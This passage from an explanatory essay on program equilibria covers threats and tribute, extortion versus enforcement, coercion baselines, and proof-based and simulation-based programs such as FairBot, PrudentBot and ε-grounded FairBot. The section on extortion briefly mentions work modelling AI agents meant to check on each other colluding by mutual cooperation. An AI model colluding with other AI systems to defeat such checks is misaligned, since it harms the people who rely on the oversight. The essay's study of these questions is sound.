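In the program game, A's only decision is which program to submit, so subgame perfection adds no further requirement. She weights her loss from an attack by its probability, which is zero in equilibrium. As the lecture notes *Credible commitments* point out, the maker of a threat loses something only if the threat fails. Tribute would therefore still be an equilibrium even if A stood to lose 200 from an attack instead of 2.

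The threat would fail if A could replace her program after reading B's. Once she saw that B's program kept his money, she would switch to peace, and B could count on that. This kind of problem also arises in cryptographic protocols. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* argues that natural versions of subgame perfection are too strict for these protocols, and proposes a weaker standard, "threat-free Nash equilibrium", that still excludes empty threats.

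### When programs make mistakes

Suppose B means to pay, but his program fails to with probability q. When it fails, A's program attacks him. On average, A gets 4(1 − q) and B gets 2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q, so both get less as mistakes become more likely.

Trembling-hand perfection, which *Analysis of trembling hand perfect equilibria in quantum games* (2007) credits to Selten, tests whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. The equilibrium must be the limit of equilibria in games where players choose each of their other strategies with some small probability, as that probability approaches zero. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that subgame perfection isn't enough because it assumes everyone will play the equilibrium from any point onwards, so a subgame-perfect strategy may turn out badly if someone errs.

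Whether A can keep collecting tribute depends on why B pays. Suppose his program tries to pay no matter what A's program is. A then earns 4 − 4q with the threat and 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q with a program that always stays peaceful. If there is any chance of a mistake (q > 0), she should drop the threat, and B should then stop paying.

Suppose instead that B's program pays only if A's program contains the threat, and otherwise keeps his money. A gets 2 if she drops the threat and 4 − 4q if she keeps it, so keeping it is better for her as long as B's program fails less than half the time. B has a good reason to submit such a program, because it saves him the tribute if A submits a peaceful program by mistake, but it also gives A a reason to keep the threat. If the players can choose only from the programs just described, this equilibrium therefore survives small mistakes. Tennenholtz's construction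 has the same structure, since B's program keeps his money whenever A's text differs from the expected text.

Mistakes also give A a reason to make her threat milder. Attacking a non-payer every time lowers A's payoff by 2 and B's by 8, compared with leaving him alone. Attacking with a probability just above one quarter lowers A's expected payoff by about ½ and B's by about 2, and B still prefers to pay. If nobody ever made mistakes, A would have no reason to choose the milder threat.

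If A's program compares texts, a stray space after PAY also sets off the attack, and B gets −5, the worst payoff in the table, even though he paid. Punishing small deviations less would be better, but how much less is an open question. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says it is unclear what should happen to a player who cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. Programs would carry out their threats when players fail to coordinate on an equilibrium, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that work on program games has concentrated on equilibria, not on these failures.

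### Enforcing cooperation or extorting payment?

CliqueBot and A's program share a clause that punishes the other program if its text isn't the required one, although most people would say that CliqueBot enforces cooperation and A's program extorts money.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to distinguish extortion from trade by comparing payoffs with a default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a threat. The table applies the post's main conditions for extortion to the three examples, using the base game's equilibrium as the default.

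| Condition for extortion | Tribute | CliqueBot | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is the best result for the threatener | yes (4) | yes (2) | no (1, default 3) |
| Compliance is worse than the default for the victim | yes (2, default 4) | no (2, default 0) | yes (1, default 3) |
| Punishing is worse than the default for the threatener | yes (0, default 2) | no (0 in both cases) | yes (0, default 3) |
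| Punishment is worse than the default for the victim | yes (−4, default 4) | no (0 in both cases) | yes (−3, default 3) |

Only tribute meets all the conditions for extortion. The threats in the waste game hurt everybody, but they aren't extortion because nobody profits from them. CliqueBot leads to a good outcome if we count only the two players. But Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check on each other. In that case, the agents' success is bad for the people relying on the checks.

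These verdicts depend on the choice of default. The post's example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans' default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore see itself as responding to the other's violation.

Philosophers who write about coercion have the same difficulty and call the default a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that a threat and an offer have the same logical form, "I will do this if and only if you do that". A robber and a company that sells a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life". A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. In the tribute game, that outcome is an attack, which gives B −4, but we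 still have to choose the baseline to compare it with.

One baseline is the base game's equilibrium, which is attractive because we can often calculate it from the payoff table. But changing one payoff can change whether a threat counts as making the outcome worse. Suppose that A enjoys attacking a B who keeps his money, so that it gives her 3 instead of 0. The base game's only equilibrium is then for A to attack and B to keep his money, for payoffs of 3 and −4. A can submit the same program as before and raise the payoffs to 4 and 2, so her threat is now a Pareto improvement over this baseline.

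Robert Nozick's best-known example, from 1969, has the same structure. A slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, yet hardly anyone would deny that the slave is acting under a threat. A more technical problem is that the game of the two friends has two equilibria, one at the opera and one at the boxing, and each friend would name a different one as the baseline.

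**No interaction.** The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on his view, calls this the subtraction baseline. It was meant for cases like a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a poorer offer. To apply this baseline to the tribute game, we need to know what B would have if A did not exist, which the payoff table doesn't show.

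The Alignment Forum post includes a hard case for this baseline too. One person has water, another has food, and both will die if they don't trade. Compared with dying, even terms that require one of them to hand over nearly everything count as an offer. Frankfurt accepts that withholding a benefit can be a threat if the recipient badly needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere and has to pay an unfair or improper price. This covers a drug supplier who will supply an addict only if the addict beats someone up. But we then need to know what a fair price is, and subtraction doesn't determine that. David Zimmerman adds the case of an employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. He argues that we should compare the offer with what the worker could have had without this interference.

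**Entitlement.** Alan Wertheimer says that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that it would violate his rights. This gives the right answer about the slave owner. In the tribute game, whether A's program makes a threat would then depend on what happened before the game. If B stole the money from A last week, A's program is collecting a debt, though with a penalty several times as large.

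Blackmail is difficult for this view. A witness to a crime may report it, and the criminal has no right to her silence. Yet if she threatens to report him unless he enrols in a clinical trial, many would say she is coercing him. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common repair, which counts a threat as illegitimate if the threatened act has no proper connection to the demand. In another of Kiener's examples, a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot." The officer may be entirely in the right, but the threat still looks like coercion.

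Letting the victim's preferences set the baseline doesn't work either. Michael Gorr does this in every case. Customers would like free electricity, so on his view a company that cuts off people who don't pay seems to be coercing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr also openly accepts that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television habit and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

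Wertheimer thinks that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That is sensible for a court, which can look at the circumstances of each case, but a program that has to refuse extortion and comply with legitimate enforcement needs its baseline written in beforehand, because neither the payoff table nor the other program's source code contains one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies a way to avoid this problem by making an AI agent care about an additional thing, so that others threaten that instead of what its owner values. According to the paper, one advantage of this approach is that it requires no judgement about the underlying bargaining position.

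## What can programs threaten by proving things about each other?

A program that compares texts punishes every player whose program doesn't have the expected text, even if that program would have acted as required. A program could avoid this by working out what the other program will do. FairBot, for example, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev worked out in an unpublished draft what two FairBots do when they meet, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) built a general theory of such programs around his result.

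### FairBot

"Proof" here means a formal proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Any text, including a program's source code, can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, so a claim about what a program does can be stated as a claim about numbers. Proofs are texts too, so arithmetic can also express the claim that a proof of some statement P exists, which logicians write as □P.

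FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that a program cooperates with FairBot when that program actually defects. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot and every other program that defects against it, so its designer never gets −1.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this case, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. Critch and colleagues later gave audiences totalling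 about 100 computer science students and faculty five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and around 95% predicted defection.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" (written □P → P), then it can prove P.

A sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though the conditional sounds safe to assert about any statement. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if Peano Arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

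For FairBot, the conditional holds simply because of how the program works. Take two FairBots, perhaps by different designers. Let P be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano Arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

```
1. □Q → P                     (the first program's code)
2. □P → Q                     (the second program's code)
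3. □(P and Q) → □P and □Q     (a proof of both gives a proof of each)
4. □(P and Q) → (P and Q)     (from 1, 2 and 3)
5. P and Q                    (from 4, by Löb's theorem)
```

Since a proof of cooperation exists, both programs find one and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Write G for the goal, "P and Q", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then G". Gödel's technique for making a formula mention its own number guarantees that there is such a sentence. The argument then runs as follows:

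```
1. L ↔ (□L → G)       (the definition of L)
2. □L → □(□L → G)     (from 1)
3. □L → □□L           (checking a proof of L proves that L is provable)
4. □L → □G            (from 2 and 3)
5. □G → G             (line 4 of the argument above)
6. □L → G             (from 4 and 5)
7. L                  (from 1 and 6)
8. □L                 (because line 7 proves L)
9. G                  (from 6 and 8)
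```

Only line 5 depends on the programs. L refers to itself directly, so there is no endless regress in which one program has to prove that the other proves that the first one proves, and so on.

The same argument can't show that both FairBots defect, even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both coherent in the decision trees of van der Hoek and his co-authors. A FairBot defects only when there is no proof that the other program cooperates. A proof that the other program defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So Peano Arithmetic can prove the conditional that Löb's theorem needs for cooperation, but not the one it needs for defection.

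A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, as is a pair of CliqueBots. If one player submits a different program, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if the new program does, so the player who switched gets at most 2. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots still cooperate when their source code differs by an extra space. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can even be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in incompatible systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

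### Tribute by proof

In the tribute game, where A can attack B and B can pay A, suppose the designers submit these two programs:

- A's program stays peaceful if it proves that B's program pays, and otherwise attacks.
- B's program pays if it proves that A's program stays peaceful, and otherwise keeps the money.

Let P be the statement that A's program stays peaceful and Q the statement that B's program pays. The code gives □Q → P and □P → Q, which are the first two lines of the argument about the FairBots. The rest of that argument applies unchanged, so A's program stays peaceful and B's program pays. A gets 4 and B gets 2.

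The two programs form an equilibrium for the same reasons as the earlier pair, in which A's program accepted only the text PAY. The new version accepts any program that it can prove will pay, even if the program's text contains stray spaces. A is therefore less likely to carry out her threat by accident, so submitting the program is less risky for her. Proofs make extortion more robust, as they do cooperation.

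They can also sustain waste. In the game with Normal, Waste and Harm, suppose each program chooses Waste if it proves that the other does, and Harm otherwise. The same five-line argument shows that both choose Waste and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both chose Normal. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, since the other program chooses Harm unless it proves that hers chooses Waste.

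Duclaux and colleagues remark that programs of this kind make no reference to payoffs. The argument requires only that each program does its part once it has proved that the other will do its own, and the designers can choose any parts they like. Barasz and colleagues include this difficulty among their open problems. They write that natural analogues of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but give no insight into how to resolve it.

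In a related theory, Peters and Szentes (2012, *Definable and Contractible Contracts*) let each player write a contract, definable in a formal language, that determines her action from the Gödel numbers of the other players' contracts. This lets contracts refer to each other without an infinite regress. Other papers avoid the regress by restricting the contracts that players may choose, as Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*.

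When the players have no private information, Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem, so a more expressive language still allows the bad outcomes that text comparison can sustain. When players do have private information, such as what an outcome is worth to them, the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central mechanism designer, who sets the rules for everybody, could support. Critch notes that the formulas in this theory aren't computable, so nobody could run them as programs.

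### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so its designer gets 2 when she could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and illustrate it with a facetious example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread it in return.

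They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if the other program passes two tests. PrudentBot must be able to prove that the other program cooperates with it, and also that the other program would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. The outcomes are as follows, with the action of the program on the left first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
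|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| **PrudentBot** | defects, cooperates | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

The second test needs a stronger proof system than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic can easily prove that DefectBot defects. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so this rules out a proof that DefectBot cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself.

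PrudentBot runs its second test in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it couldn't prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

PrudentBot threatens to punish any program that would not punish DefectBot, even one that would cooperate with PrudentBot. Some strategies in repeated games similarly punish players who don't carry out a punishment. Critch and colleagues suggest that programs like PrudentBot could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

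Barasz and colleagues study what they call modal agents, programs that act only on what they can prove about the other program's behaviour towards themselves and towards simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent must consider how the other program treats some third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If it considers only how the other program treats it, then once it provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates back, and the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

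A demand that refers to a third program can also be pointless. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with DefectBot. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. So no program can do best against every opponent, because somebody could always write one that punishes it. But modal agents can't punish a program for how it is written, because they treat two programs alike if the two provably do the same thing against every opponent.

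### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot as described so far can't run on a computer, because when no proof exists, the search never ends. LaVictoire and colleagues instead assume that programs can consult an oracle that determines what is provable. Critch's version of FairBot stops searching after checking every possible proof of up to k characters. Löb's theorem doesn't address the length of proofs, so Critch had to prove a new version that does.

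Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Their code gives

□ₖp(k) → p(k), for every k.

According to Critch's theorem, if the system can prove this for all k at once, then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Roughly, this is because the proof is nearly the same for every k, except that it has to mention the number k, and a number a thousand times larger takes only three more decimal digits to write. The required length therefore grows like the logarithm of k, while the limit grows like k and eventually exceeds it. Below the threshold, both programs may run out of characters and defect.

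Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and if both limits on proof length are large enough. Each program's limit must also allow for the length of the other program's text. The programs can be different and can have different limits.

Nobody has shown how large these limits have to be in practice, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. The search could also be slow. If a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so designers who know the right proof can have their programs try it first and finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts leave designers less freedom to write their programs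 differently, so designers may again need some of the advance coordination that FairBot was meant to remove.

### Strict and lenient defaults

A program with a limit on proofs needs a default action for when it finds none. FairBot with such a limit is strict, since it defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues abbreviate this rule to DUPOC, and Duclaux and colleagues call the program DupocBot. Its lenient counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

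If CupodBot can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. CupodBot defects only after proving that the other program will, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. One might therefore expect two CupodBots to get along better than two DupocBots.

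When the limit is large, both CupodBots defect instead. If there is a short enough proof that both defect, both will find it and defect. The limited version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They suggest that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other, and may stop once each can read the other's rules well enough to predict a breach.

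A lenient default has the same effect in the tribute game. Suppose that A's program attacks only if it proves that B's program keeps the money, and B's program keeps the money only if it proves that A's program attacks. Löb's theorem now yields an attack and no payment:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Tribute game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both programs strict** | both cooperate (2, 2) | peace and payment (4, 2) |
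| **Both programs lenient** | both defect (0, 0) | attack and no payment (0, −4) |

The lenient pair isn't an equilibrium, because B could get 2 by paying. But designers who thought they were being generous could easily end up with it.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument isn't a proof because the names of the actions also appear inside the proof checker, and swapping them in the two programs doesn't swap them there.

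Duclaux and colleagues solve this by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a search for a proof of one statement succeeds exactly when the search for its swapped version does. Swapping the actions everywhere in two programs therefore also swaps the actions they take against each other.

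Swapping cooperation and defection turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other. This gives the same pair in reverse order, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that the other program does, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit, and their designers get 3 and −1 respectively. This "transposition argument" holds for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify, but a designer might use a system that treats the two actions differently.

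They checked their results in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks each theorem, but they still need to trust the underlying logic library and check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

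The same work corrects a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who thought that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so if DIMCID defects, its condition is true no matter what the other program does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore yield a proof of its condition, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, it defects against every program once its limit is large enough. In the tribute game, a program that attacks if it can prove "if I stay peaceful, B keeps his money" sounds like a measured threat, but for the same reason it attacks even a B who always pays.

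### When no proof turns up

Löb's theorem is useful when a program acts because it has found a proof, but not when it acts because a search has failed. Proving that a search fails may take more characters than the search allows.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of length at most k that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so AntiBot's search fails and it defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is true, but any proof of it is longer than k.

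B could use this trick to escape a lenient threat. Suppose A's program attacks only if it finds a proof of length at most k that B's program keeps the money. B submits a program that looks for the same proof, pays if it finds one, and otherwise keeps the money. No such proof can exist, so B's program keeps the money, A's program doesn't attack, and B gets 4. A strict program would attack, because it couldn't prove that B's program pays. So A needs the strict default for her threat to work against a clever B.

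A strict program may punish a program that has complied. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it proves that the other program's text is identical to CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails, in no more characters than that search was allowed. If no proof is that short, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

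Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The question is tied to an unsolved problem in logic, which is how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε for some ε greater than 0. It is unknown whether about n symbols are enough, but they are if DupocBot finds its proof.

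Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, and show how the other nine depend on questions of this kind. By default, they assume the missing proofs are too long, then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

PrudentBot has the same problem when its proofs are limited. Without a limit, it can use PA+1 to show that a search in Peano Arithmetic fails, but the version that Duclaux and colleagues study looks for both proofs in the same system and within the same limit. Whether two copies cooperate depends on how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

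### Programs that resist proof

A strict program requires compliance that it can verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot gives nothing to cooperators made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse efficiently. Suppose that B's program in the tribute game pays, but only after a calculation so complicated that A's program can't prove it will. A's program then attacks, leaving B with −5 and A with 1. Both would have done better if B had submitted the single instruction PAY.

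B can usually avoid this by writing a simpler program, and A's threat in the tribute game gives him a good reason to make it easy to verify that he will pay. Critch and colleagues see this kind of incentive as a benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where DupocBot rewards programs for being easy to understand as well as for cooperating.

Some programs can't easily be made simpler. A large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there may be no short proof of what it will do. If B submits such a network and A's program can prove nothing about it, a strict program attacks whether or not the network pays, and a lenient one stays peaceful in both cases. B therefore does better by keeping his money, which gives him −4 instead of −5 under attack and 4 instead of 2 in peace. The threat can't make the network pay, but it can still push B towards submitting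 a program that A's can prove things about.

Duclaux and colleagues describe the gap between their small programs and large neural networks as a major obstacle to applying the theory. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, will identify features that other agents can reason about.

Critch and colleagues argue that similar results may hold for agents that form beliefs by means other than proof, such as machine learning. Such an agent would need to be able to represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about these derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues leave open what counts as a belief or a derivation in such a system.

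They also show that a program can cooperate without proving that the other is certain to cooperate. In one variant, each program cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other does so with probability at least q. When q is at least one half and the limit on proof length is large enough, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. At q = 0.9, that is at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. But each program still needs a formal proof about the other's probabilities, and for a large neural network there may be no proof short enough to find.

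## What can programs threaten by simulating each other?

A simulation-based program runs the other player's program and responds to the resulting action. This works even if the other program is too complicated to prove anything about, as a neural network may be, provided it finishes in a reasonable time.

Two programs that always simulate each other before acting would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having a program occasionally act without running a simulation. Its program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own source code as the input and copies the resulting action.

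### ε-grounded FairBot

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. At each level, the program has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain of simulations eventually ends, after nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move until both real programs cooperate. Only one program needs a positive ε, since one exit is enough to end the chain.

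Now let Column submit some other program, which cooperates with probability c against Row's ε-grounded FairBot. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so Column gets

3(ε + (1 − ε)c) − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

A constant defector (c = 0) gets 3ε and a constant cooperator (c = 1) gets 2. The formula is linear in c, so no value in between does better than both. Cooperation is therefore a best reply as long as ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound for a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs.

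If ε is small, the program also responds to a player who cooperates 95% of the time by cooperating just over 95% of the time. Whether that makes it "robust" is partly a matter of taste. Oesterheld tells Filan that robustness is an intuitive notion in this literature, and that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found the lack of a formal definition strange. Roughly, a program should respond to what the other program does, not to how its designer wrote it.

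Cooperating by default is safer with simulations than with proofs. Two CupodBots, which cooperate unless they prove that the other defects, defect against each other. In a chain of simulations, the other programs copy the default action, so two programs both cooperate if their default is to cooperate and both defect if it is to defect.

### Collecting tribute by simulation

A can threaten B in the same way. With probability ε, her program stays peaceful without checking anything. Otherwise it runs B's program, stays peaceful if B's program pays, and attacks if B's program keeps the money. If B's program is the single instruction PAY, A gets her maximum of 4, so only B could gain by submitting a different program.

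If B's program always keeps the money, A's program attacks with probability 1 − ε, and B gets 4ε − 4(1 − ε) = 8ε − 4, which is at most 2 when ε ≤ 3/4. But B can do better by keeping the money with some probability q < 1.

The simulated run and the real run draw separate random numbers, so B's program may keep the money in one and pay in the other. A's program attacks with probability (1 − ε)q, whether or not B has really paid. An attack costs B 8 if he kept his money (−4 instead of 4) and 7 if he paid (−5 instead of 2), which averages 7 + q. His payoff is therefore

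2 + 2q − (1 − ε)q(7 + q).

B gains from this whenever 2 > (1 − ε)(7 + q). The right-hand side is smallest when q is close to zero, so to deter every q, A needs 2 ≤ 7(1 − ε). The threat therefore holds if ε is at most 5/7, not 3/4. At ε = 0.73, for example, B would lose by always refusing but does best by keeping his money about a fifth of the time. This gains him only about 0.01, but occasional defiance is worth much more in the pirates' game.

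A's program punishes B for what a simulated copy of B's program did, so it can attack B even when B has paid. Suppose B's program is meant to pay but fails 5% of the time, and ε is tiny. A's program then attacks about 5% of the time, and B has paid in 19 out of 20 of those cases.

In return, A's threat works even when B submits a neural network that nobody can analyse. Unlike a strict proof-based program, a simulation-based one can run the network, see that it pays and stay peaceful, so B has a reason to submit a network that pays.

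Simulation can sustain waste too. In the game with Normal, Waste and Harm, suppose that each program chooses Waste outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent, choosing Waste if the opponent does and Harm if it doesn't. A player who switches to Normal with probability q gains 2q, but her opponent then plays Harm with probability (1 − ε)q, which lowers her payoff by 6. She has no reason to switch if ε is at most 2/3.

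### A repeated game inside a single round

These chains of simulations have the structure of a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues treat the innermost simulation as the first round and the real decision as the last. After each round there is another with probability 1 − ε, and a program can't determine whether its round is the last. In these terms, ε-grounded FairBot plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

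The bounds on ε therefore match conditions from repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, trigger strategies sustain cooperation if players value each round at least one third as much as the previous one. With 1 − ε in place of that discount, the condition becomes ε ≤ 2/3. In a repeated tribute game, if B keeps his money once, he gains 2. In the next round he pays but is attacked anyway, and loses 7. Discounting this loss by 1 − ε gives 2 ≤ 7(1 − ε) again.

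Oesterheld converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. However, each program runs at most one simulation, so it can respond only to the other player's latest move.

This rules out some bargains. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3, which he can keep or send to player 2. Money he sends doubles to $6, and player 2 then either keeps $4 and returns $2, or keeps $2 and returns $4. Suppose the plan is for player 1 to send the money and player 2 to be generous about half the time, so that each averages about $3. One greedy action doesn't show that player 2 has broken the plan, because the plan includes greedy actions. With a longer memory, the programs could follow a fixed sequence of greedy and generous rounds and detect any departure from it.

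### Whom to punish

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation can then start two more, and the tree may grow faster than it dies out. Let h be the probability that it ever finishes. Either the program acts immediately, or both of the simulations it starts have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, the probability that the programs finish is the smaller solution. With ε = 0.1, they finish one time in nine.

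Programs can get around this by each simulating just one of the others, picked at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. A program that observes defection defects, which hurts both other players, so it doesn't matter who defected first. Cooper and colleagues calculate that cooperation holds if ε is at most 1/3.

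In another of their games it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, all three get 6. A defector gains 5, so a penalty of 3 from player 1 isn't enough to deter her. The other player must also defect in response, which lowers the first defector's payoff by another 3.

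Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's and observes a defection. Player 2 may be cheating, or he may be punishing player 3 for a defection further down the chain. If player 1 guesses wrong, she takes 3 from the punisher and gives it to the cheater. Cooper and colleagues show that, for programs of the original kind, no rule for choosing whom to simulate and whom to punish after each observation makes cooperation an equilibrium.

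### Counting rounds together

In their solution, programs work out which round they are in before they simulate anything. In the first version, all programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first number below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is three, so the programs are in the fourth round.

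A program computes what happened in round three by running all the players' programs, including its own, on the same list without the first number, which makes their count two. Removing two numbers takes them back to round two, and removing three takes them back to round one, where they act immediately. A simulated program can't detect that numbers are missing, because the remaining list looks like any other list of random numbers. Every simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process always ends, however many players there are.

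Each program now has the whole history of who did what in each earlier round, so Player 1 can see who defected first and punish that player. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, such programs can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than her minimax value. These outcomes include coordinated ones, like the coin toss between the opera and the boxing, as well as the full tribute and the waste equilibrium.

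A player might try to spoil this by randomising privately. But if a simulated program uses private random numbers, the program simulating it receives a special symbol instead of an action, and can punish the player for that.

Run time is a more practical worry. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions it even for the original two-player program, and here the number of simulations grows quickly. With three players and ten earlier rounds, one program would trigger 4¹⁰ − 1 simulations, about a million. Nearly all are repeats, because there are only three programs to run in each of ten rounds. If the programs store and reuse each result, 30 simulations are enough. Otherwise, the expected run time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs always finish.

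### The pirates without a shared list

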